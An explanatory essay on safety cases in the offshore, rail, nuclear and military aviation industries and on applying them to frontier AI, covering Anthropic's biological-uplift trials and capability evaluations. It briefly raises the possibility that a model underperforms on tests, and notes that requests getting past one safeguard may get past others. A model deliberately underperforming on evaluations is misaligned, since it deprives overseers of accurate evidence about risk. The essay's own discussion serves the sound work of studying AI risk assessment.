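On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate escaped and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 men, many of whom had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters that couldn't land because of the smoke.

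A government inspector had visited the Piper Alpha oil platform the month before it exploded in 1988 and found little wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, considered such inspections almost useless as a test of safety. His 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. He wanted each operator to examine its own installation systematically and submit a safety case. He also wanted regulations that set goals instead of detailed rules, and a regulator separate from the Department of Energy, which was responsible for both encouraging oil production and overseeing safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over responsibility for offshore safety in 1991.

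The first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992, and by November 1995 HSE had accepted a case for every installation in British waters. Operators had to resubmit their cases every three years. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced this requirement with a thorough review at least every five years, so that operators would spend less time reproducing documents that had barely changed. Operators still need the regulator's acceptance before making a material change.

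The current rules are the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They put into British law a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, they add protection of the sea and coastal economies to the original aim of protecting the workforce. They also require a corporate policy on preventing major accidents and make company officers responsible for ensuring that it works.

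An offshore case must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show how the operator controls them. It must also show that the company's management system is adequate and audited. The installation cannot operate until the authorities accept the case, which gives them more direct control than a power to inspect the installation later.

Cullen's most concrete requirement was a temporary refuge, a place where everyone can shelter from fire, smoke and explosions while the crew works out how to escape. The operator has to state how long the refuge will last and show that it is likely to survive that long. In its guidance, HSE has limited the chance of losing the refuge too soon to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and it expects operators to do better where reasonably practicable.

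Operators use quantified risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident, multiplying the probabilities along each route to it. Suppose an offshore platform has a large gas leak once in 50 years, one such leak in 20 ignites, and one fire in ten breaches the crew's refuge. The refuge would then fail once in 10,000 years. The operator repeats the calculation for other leaks, collisions and structural failures, and adds up the results. The operator can also use these calculations to decide where to spend money. For example, halving the number of leaks would reduce the risk as much as halving the chance that a fire breaches the refuge.

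HSE warns in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance for major-hazard inspectors, that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the imaginary platform had a large leak every five years rather than every 50, this one route would use up the whole limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE therefore lets inspectors settle many decisions by professional judgement, perhaps with a rough cost-benefit calculation. If the uncertainty is large or the worst accident would kill many people, the operator should adopt any measure that looks reasonable at first sight.

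A calculation that gives the refuge's fire doors a one in ten chance of failure is wrong if the doors have rusted open. Since 1996, offshore operators have had to list equipment whose failure could cause a major accident, and equipment that would prevent or limit one, and have independent specialists examine it throughout the installation's life. Engineers call this verification, and the 2015 regulations extended it to equipment that protects the environment. The specialists must not check their own work, but the operator chooses and pays them, so they are less independent than HSE's inspectors.

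### Rail: from safety cases to certificates

Rail companies began writing safety cases when the government broke up and privatised British Rail. Under regulations made in 1994, each train company submitted its case to Railtrack, the company that owned the tracks, and Railtrack submitted its own to HSE. A private company was therefore judging the safety of its own customers. In October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and hit another, killing 31 people. New regulations in 2000 gave HSE the job of accepting the train companies' cases as well. Lord Cullen, who also led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, thought safety cases should encourage people to ["think as actively as they can to reduce risks"].

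In 2006, Britain replaced rail safety cases with a system based on European law. A train company now needs a safety certificate and a track manager needs a safety authorisation, both issued by the Office of Rail and Road. Applicants describe their safety management system, including how they identify hazards, train staff and investigate accidents. They don't have to argue in a single document that their whole operation is safe enough, but they must still reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

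The closest thing to a safety case is now the assessment of a significant change, such as a new type of train or signalling system. The company proposing the change follows the common safety method, a European procedure that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It decides whether the change is significant by considering how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily it could be reversed. It then identifies the hazards and may accept each one in any of three ways:

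- **Codes of practice.** The company follows a recognised standard that covers the hazard. The seats on a new train might meet an established fire standard, in which case nobody has to calculate the chance of a seat fire.
- **Comparison with a reference system.** The company shows that the risk is no higher than on a similar system that has already proved acceptably safe. If the new train uses the same door controls as an older one on similar routes, the older train's record may be enough.
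- **Explicit estimation.** The company estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how serious the harm will be, in words or numbers. It may need to do this for a new kind of battery with no established standard or comparable record.

If a technical system's failure could directly kill many people, the method sets a criterion of one failure per billion operating hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous use. An independent assessor checks that the company has applied the method properly and that the results support its conclusion.

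Comparison with a reference system resembles the marginal-risk argument for AI, in which a developer compares a new model with those already available. But a rail company can use an old system as its reference only if that system is acceptably safe. An AI developer can show that its model adds little to the existing risk without showing that the existing risk is acceptable.

### What a life cost on the railway

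*Taking Safe Decisions*, guidance from the rail industry's safety and standards body, RSSB, explains how the industry applies the reasonably practicable test. When companies weigh costs against benefits, they count injuries as fractions of a death. The guidance separates the legal test from a company's commercial reasons for improving safety, such as protecting its reputation. A company may pay for a measure for commercial reasons even if the law wouldn't require it.

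The hardest decision was whether to require automatic train protection to guard against trains passing red signals. The system continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. A public inquiry recommended it after a collision at Clapham Junction killed 35 people in 1988, although faulty wiring had caused that collision and the system would not have corrected it. British Rail estimated in 1994 that fitting the system across the network would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, and the government decided not to require it.

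Engineers then developed a cheaper alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System. It applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but it cannot stop the fastest trains in time. In the summer of 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, ministers made regulations requiring companies to fit train protection by the start of 2004. The programme cost more than £500 million, and estimates of the cost per death prevented were around £10 million.

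That was more than seven times HSE's 2003 value of preventing a fatality. The companies would have had to install the system under a disproportion factor of 10 but not under a factor of 3. In practice, the regulations required it whichever factor applied. The estimate was also sensitive to a few rare accidents. On these round figures, the system would prevent about 50 deaths over its lifetime. Preventing one more collision as deadly as Ladbroke Grove would raise the total to about 81 and reduce the cost per death prevented to about £6 million.

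### How far each industry trusts its numbers

In all three industries, the company that creates the risk has to make the safety argument, and someone outside the project has to examine it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the offshore authorities judge whether a particular installation is safe, while the Office of Rail and Road mostly judges whether a company can manage its own risks.

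The nuclear industry relies most heavily on numbers, with published figures for risks ranging from routine doses to accidents that kill 100 people. Offshore operators also calculate their risks in detail, but HSE treats the results as rough, and the best-known limit applies only to the refuge. A rail company can often introduce a new train without estimating the probability of most of its hazards, because it can rely on standards and comparisons with existing trains.

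The three industries make their cases differently partly because they have different amounts of experience with accidents. Railways have run for two centuries and record thousands of minor incidents a year, so engineers can often see whether a precaution works. Offshore operators have records of leaks and fires, although disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are very rare. Nuclear engineers have hardly any major accidents to count, so they have to calculate probabilities from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. The nuclear industry therefore depends most on calculated probabilities and is least able to check them against actual disasters, which is a good reason for ONR to demand design-basis analysis as well.

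In its now withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, for onshore chemical sites, HSE called full quantified assessment the best available way to study accidents that kill many people, but acknowledged that operators were reluctant to do it because it took so much time and skill. HSE asked for descriptive assessments where the risk was low and full calculations only as the risk approached the upper limit. It gave its inspectors quick methods for estimating which sites needed full calculations.

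## How much evidence does a claim of very low risk need?

The lower figure set by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people is 1 in 10 million a year. Operators can't run a reactor long enough to check this directly, so they build the claim from smaller ones that they can check. A 2007 British Ministry of Defence procedure allowed a safety case to draw on factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information. In practice, industrial cases combine five main kinds of evidence.

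| Evidence | What it can support | Where it runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating records | How often fairly common failures happen in real use | Rare accidents, new designs and changed conditions |
| Component tests | The failure rate of a pump, valve or switch | How the parts behave together |
| Fault and event trees | An estimate for an accident that nobody has seen | Causes that nobody thought of, and failures that share a cause |
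| Design standards | That the design avoids mistakes engineers already know about | New technology, and how much risk remains |
| Independent review | That someone outside the project has looked for errors | Errors that the reviewer shares or has no time to find |

### From common failures to rare accidents

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. Here is a small one for a hypothetical fuel depot, with the chance of each failure every time the depot fills a tank:

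- **The tank overflows: 1 in 50,000.** *This requires both of the following.*
  - Filling continues past the safe level: 1 in 500. *Either failure is enough.*
    - The gauge sticks: 1 in 1,000.
    - The operator misreads the gauge: 1 in 1,000.
  - The emergency cut-off fails: 1 in 100. *Either failure is enough.*
    - The high-level switch fails: 1 in 200.
    - The valve jams open: 1 in 200.

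Engineers add the probabilities where either failure is enough and multiply them where both must happen. If the depot fills the tank 50 times a year, the tank should overflow once in 1,000 years. The depot's staff could never observe a rate that low, but they could check the failure probabilities at the bottom of the fault tree with a few thousand tests.

An event tree works forwards from the overflow to a fire and then to deaths. Engineers multiply the probabilities along each branch, as offshore operators do for gas leaks.

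Multiplying gives too low a figure if the failures share a cause, as with the two diesel generators that ran on the same contaminated fuel. Suppose a technician sometimes sets both the gauge and the high-level switch using the same wrong tank height, and that one fill in 5,000 happens while both are set wrong. The tank will then overflow about once in 91 years, eleven times as often as the tree predicts. Testing the parts separately may not reveal the problem, because the gauge moves freely and the switch works, but at the wrong level.

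Engineers can make hardware failures nearly independent by putting the parts in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but human mistakes are harder to separate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that runs three versions of a program, each written by a different team, and takes the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

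John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test the assumption that the versions would fail independently. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that separately developed versions of a program can fail together more often than independence would predict, even if the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 100 is hard, and each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, a given pair would fail together on one in a million, but the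 pair actually fails together on one in 10,000. An AI developer with several safeguards has the same problem if requests that get past one safeguard also tend to get past the others.

### The rule of three

Without a tree, the most direct evidence for a low failure rate is a long run of trials with no failures. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is:

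> (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would be only 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

> upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
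| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester would then need about 474,000 trials to support a bound of 1 in 100,000. If each trial is a year of operation, then even with no accidents, 400 identical plants would have to run for 750 years to support the same bound.

The bound also holds only under conditions like those in the trials. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be a statistically fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. This is a serious problem for claims about misuse, because attackers search for the inputs that work. A model could handle 300,000 ordinary requests safely and still give dangerous help to someone who spent a week looking for the right wording.

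Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what a person should believe after watching a program run without failing. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees the program run for 1,000 hours should think it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To conclude from the same test that it will probably last a million hours, they would need to have believed almost as much beforehand.

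### Why testing software isn't enough

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement isn't excessive.

Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

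Programmers fix faults as they find them, so they might hope to predict a program's later reliability from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. One would have met the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault would have taken about 340,000 years. Even the quickest of the six would have needed 45,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults tends to improve a system's reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. The rarer faults that remain take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

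Engineers often avoid this problem with physical structures by testing them under extra stress. If a beam holds two tonnes, it will almost certainly hold one. Software has no equivalent, because a program may handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks nearly the same.

Systems that act rarely can be much faster to test. Butler and Finelli found that if a system received only one input a day, and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 months instead of over a million years. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, and that they may miss ways to reduce risk if they don't, though he doesn't think it will be practical in every case.

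Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), but observe that the test equipment then becomes the source of doubt. A billion simulated runs prove little if the simulator is unrealistic or the checking program can't detect a wrong answer. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show about software, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

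Aviation regulators responded to the problem by certifying software on the basis of good development practice, with no numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance the original target demanded. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nobody knew beforehand how good it was, their formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. A long failure-free test strengthens the case, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

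A better solution is to design the plant so that it doesn't depend on nearly perfect software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let an operator assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. An operator that needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate means of protection. Two systems that each failed once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures were independent.

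### Testing the argument itself

An assessor also has to decide how much to trust the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually leave a margin for error by making conservative assumptions. In *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the nuclear industry's Safety Case Forum gives the example of an accident that would probably expose a worker to 15 millisieverts, where a conservative analyst might estimate the dose at 60.

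Caution matters most where a small change in conditions could have a large effect. For instance, a radioactive liquid may be harmless to store at its average level of activity, but at the top of its range it may generate enough heat to cause accidents that the analysis left out.

Conservative assumptions multiply like probabilities. If an analyst makes three, each ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated radiation dose will be 1,000 times too high. The company might then send workers into a radioactive area for extra maintenance, giving them real doses to guard against a greatly exaggerated accident. It might also delay dismantling an old building, which leaves the hazard in place for longer. ONR therefore expects companies to state where their cases are optimistic or uncertain, as well as where they are cautious.

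Even a very cautious risk estimate doesn't account for a hazard that the author forgot. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, tells ONR's inspectors to decide what a safety case should cover before they read much of it, because otherwise they may follow the company's reasoning and miss the same things. Omissions are often the most serious faults, and they are seldom apparent from the document itself.

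Inspectors rarely have time to check everything. Dallas recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through every layer of references. To check the claim that a particular valve will close, an inspector might read the summary, the calculation and the test report, then check whether the company tested the same type of valve. If the evidence is weak there, it is probably weak elsewhere.

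The company's own reviewers normally examine the case first. ONR's review adds people who don't share the company's deadlines or its habits of thought, although Dallas warns that inspectors feel some of the same pressure. He also tells them not to accept a spoken assurance on a point the whole case depends on.

Some researchers want assessors to express their remaining doubt as a probability. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) set out how experts can make cautious claims even though they are never completely certain. Accounting for this doubt matters when the claimed risk is very low, because the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake may be much larger than that risk.

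### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe at about 400°C, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't get to and that had no fire suppression system. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, added another hot duct in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

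The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before the accident. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry's report in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

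BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was among them. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE's staff gave their customer the impression that the work was finished and deliberately didn't disclose how much was left. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

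Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record proved little. By the rule of three, if each year of the fleet's flying counts as one trial, 30 years without such a fire are compatible with a 10% chance of one every year. The years also weren't comparable, because the aircraft flew without the permanent refuelling equipment for the first 20 or so, and by the end it was older and flying more demanding missions.

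In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described the same faults in military safety cases more generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the conclusions were right. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about rail safety cases at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed the paperwork without checking what happened in practice.

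Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the military write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. The armed forces kept the name, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual on air system safety cases now has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

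### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor work. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) opposed introducing a safety case regime in the United States. In a 2014 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that confirmation bias leads people who set out to show that a system is safe to notice the evidence that supports them. She thinks reviewers have the same bias, and that detailed rules based on past experience work better than safety cases.

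The Nimrod case fits this description, and Haddon-Cave called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of the bias. But the dangerous pipe was about 30 years old when work on the safety case began, so MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes too far when it describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. The safety case gave people false confidence, and they missed their best chance to find the flaw. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) concludes from the same findings that safety cases are crucial, provided that people use them effectively.

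Others on the mailing list asked why the bias should affect only safety cases. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why people who certify civil aircraft under conventional rules didn't suffer from it too. Another post said that an assessor reads much the same documents under either system. Before Ladkin asked his question, Leveson had argued in a follow-up that a company following a required process can't choose which information to give the regulator.

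She is right that a compulsory test leaves less room for selective reporting, because no company can leave out a failure if all of them must run the same test and publish the result. But someone still has to judge whether the test is relevant to a new design, and rules based on past experience are only as good as that experience. Her alternative is therefore more attractive for aircraft than for technologies with a short history.

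In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, first written in 2011, Peter Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on challenging the operator's case. He had helped to develop both regimes, so he had a stake in the argument. His remedy also depends on the quality of the challenge. QinetiQ was supposed to challenge the Nimrod safety case, but its staff hadn't read the reports.

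### Do safety case regimes reduce accidents?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil and gas, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data didn't support her. But the figures he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime there started, so they can't show whether it made safety better or worse.

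A literature review that the consultancy Vectra carried out for HSE in 2003 comes closest to a systematic answer in their exchange. It found good support for the view that safety cases had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in a structured way before writing one. Views on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. But the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, and didn't measure whether there were fewer disasters. Sujan and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Science*, also cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

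Better evidence on the effects of safety cases would be hard to get. After the Piper Alpha disaster, Britain introduced safety cases at about the same time as it changed the regulator and required temporary refuges, so it is hard to separate their effects. Minor injuries happen often enough to measure, but a company's record on them is a poor guide to its risk of a major explosion.

Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether a safety case regime works. If an industry has one every 30 years on average, and a new regime makes no difference, there is still a 37% chance that the next 30 years will pass without a disaster. Many people would then credit the regime. It would take about 90 years without a disaster for the probability of such a run by luck alone to fall to 5%.

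## Can capability evaluations show that a model is too weak to help an attacker?

In their earliest safety arguments, developers mostly claimed that their models weren't capable enough to help an attacker, which can be convincing for a weak model. For their strongest models, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer make this argument about novices seeking known biological weapons, and OpenAI no longer makes it about cyberattacks. Both companies still argue that their models can't give experts the help they would need to develop new kinds of biological weapon.

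### The cyberattack template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the whole argument for cyberattacks. Their imaginary developer has to show that the model isn't capable enough to create an unacceptable risk, even with no safeguards. In outline:

- **Top claim:** releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
  - It creates no unacceptable risk of familiar kinds of attack.
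    - It can't help a person without technical training to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
      - It scores below the apprentice's level on tests of finding and exploiting flaws. *Evidence: test results.*
      - The tests and pass marks are good stand-ins for the real task. *Evidence: experiments with people, expert opinion.*
      - The testers got the model's best performance. *Evidence: records of the testing, independent review.*
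    - The same holds for the other easy routes to harm.
    - The developer has found the easiest routes. *Evidence: published research, outside experts.*
  - It creates no unacceptable risk of new kinds of attack. *Evidence: monitoring after release, a plan for revising the case, an emergency plan for withdrawing the model.*

The developer can limit testing to the threat models that require the least sophisticated capabilities, and argue that an AI model too weak for these is probably too weak for the rest.

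A developer can't let a model attack a real power station, so it needs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that stand in for the attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the developer would ideally ask untrained people and apprentices to try the same exercises with only an internet search. If apprentices solved 40% of them, a model that solved 35% would be slightly below their level.

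The developer then chooses the test settings. The model might work alone, work with occasional hints from a tester, or answer questions from a person who does the task. A low score in one setting doesn't show that the model would score low in the others. For example, an attacker with some programming skill could build an agent, a program that lets the model use tools and act on its own. The agent might achieve more than the attacker could by chatting with the model.

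The test scores are easy to check, but the case depends much more on the claims that connect them to the risk. Goemans and colleagues list ways these claims could fail. A developer under commercial pressure may choose exercises that its model does badly on. Testing skills separately may miss what a model can do by combining them. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the developer won't know to test for them. Outside reviewers can help with all of these problems, but the template also assumes that some of its lists are complete. For example, it assumes that testers have identified every important reason why a model might underperform.

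The template treats each claim as true or false, although Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign probabilities to the claims instead. If a case depends on five claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, it should be only 59% sure that all five are true, assuming the doubts are independent.

New kinds of attack need a different argument, because the developer can't write a test for something nobody has thought of. The template relies on noticing such attacks after release and withdrawing the model if necessary. This may fail if the harm comes quickly or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. It hardly works for an open-weight model, since people will already have copies.

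### Why the tests must be no harder than the attack

An inability argument is an inference from a model's failure on a test to its failure at the real task. This works only if any model that could do the real task could also pass the test. A child who can't swim one width of a pool, for example, can't swim the English Channel. The test must therefore be at least as easy as the attack it stands for, because a model could fail a harder test and still be capable of the attack.

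Evaluators can easily make a test too hard by accident. In one set of virology questions, a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones. A real attacker might get by with a partly correct answer, or ask again. The number of attempts also matters. By the rule of three, a model that fails 30 times in a row could still have a 10% success rate. At that rate, an attacker who could try 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

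It is also hard to know which tests are easy for a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, gives results for two tests in which the model corrects faulty laboratory procedures. One uses well-known published procedures, and the other uses unpublished procedures that scientists wrote from their own experience. OpenAI compares the model with a human expert who does better than 80% of the experts tested.

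| Procedures | Strong human expert | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 54% | 41% |
| Unpublished | 36% | 48% |

The model found the unpublished procedures easier, although they were harder for people. A developer that ran only the test on published procedures would have found Astra below the expert level and might have taken this as evidence that it lacked the ability. The same problem affects the choice of threat models, because the easiest route for a person may not be the easiest for an AI model.

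Testers must also get the best performance out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. How hard they should try depends on the attacker. Ordinary prompting may be enough if the threat is a novice with a chatbot. For a skilled attacker, Goemans and colleagues want testers to give the model tools, build agents around it and train it further on examples of the task, until no known technique is likely to improve its score by much. Even then, testers may not match what a hostile government could achieve by training the model on a private collection of software flaws. The developer can allow for this by lowering the score at which it treats a model as dangerous.

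### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Developers use several kinds of test for biological risk. The table runs from the weakest evidence about real attackers to the strongest.

| Evidence | What testers do | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge questions | Set the model an exam | Whether it can complete a long task |
| Agent tasks | Give the model tools and a job with many steps | Whether a person could put the results into practice |
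| Expert probing | Have specialists question the model and judge its help | Whether a novice would know what to ask, or notice mistakes |
| Planning trials | Compare plans by people with and without the model | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trials | Compare practical work by people with and without the model | Whether they could obtain materials and complete a whole project |

If a model is weak, its developer may be able to stop after the tests at the top of the table. A model that knows almost no virology won't be much use to a would-be bioterrorist. But if the model does well, the result shows only that it might be dangerous, and the developer has to move on to slower and more expensive tests.

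The leading models passed the knowledge tests some time ago. On the virology questions that require identifying every true statement, 36 human experts averaged 22%, while Astra scored 56%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes results on a version of the same test only to show the trend, because every Anthropic model tested on it had outscored the human experts.

Models now do well on agent tasks too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and programming, found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one laboratory test, a model wrote instructions that a robot followed to join pieces of DNA. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, scored 0.91 on one long virology task, above the company's danger level of 0.8.

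Anthropic had the consultancy Deloitte question its models over three days, using staff with biosecurity experience. These staff judged that Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon. They also found that the model made critical errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding.

This ranking suits biology, where someone eventually has to do physical work. In cybersecurity, an agent task can be almost the same as the attack. If a model breaks into an up-to-date copy of a popular web browser in a test, that is enough to show it could do so outside the test.

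### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic also ran a controlled trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The other participants could use both the internet and a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

| Help | Average score | Compared with the control group |
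| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set its danger level at 2.8 times the control group's score, which came to 70% in this trial. Opus 4 scored below that, but its margin of error ran from 50% to 76%, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below that level. The top of Sonnet 4's range was only 53%. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards on Opus 4, though it could for Sonnet 4.

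Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical mistakes. This is reassuring about what a novice could do in two days, but a real attacker might have months to find and correct them with the model's help. The trial also had no practical component, so it didn't test whether participants could carry out a good plan.

A fixed ratio also becomes harder to exceed as free tools improve and control groups do better, even if people with the new model are closer than ever to a workable plan. If the control group had scored 36%, even a perfect plan would have scored only 2.78 times as high, and no model could have reached the danger level.

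Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide which safeguards to apply, and Opus 4.6 was going to get the stronger set anyway. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means the best-known figures describe an older model and are of limited use for judging how much harm would follow if a newer model's safeguards failed.

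Anthropic ran a different trial, on writing virology protocols, for its later model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the results, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The task was different, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table, but they do show that the newer model brought people closer to a workable protocol. The average number of failures may also hide the most important result, whether anyone produced a protocol with no critical failures.

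### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent four hours a day in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The tasks were harmless but resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody showed the participants how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

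The main result covered three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making success much less likely, or more than twice as likely.

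The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, more than twice as many, for the difference to be statistically significant.

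The secondary results are more favourable to AI:

- The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants.
- In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, and this difference was significant.
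- People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner.
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

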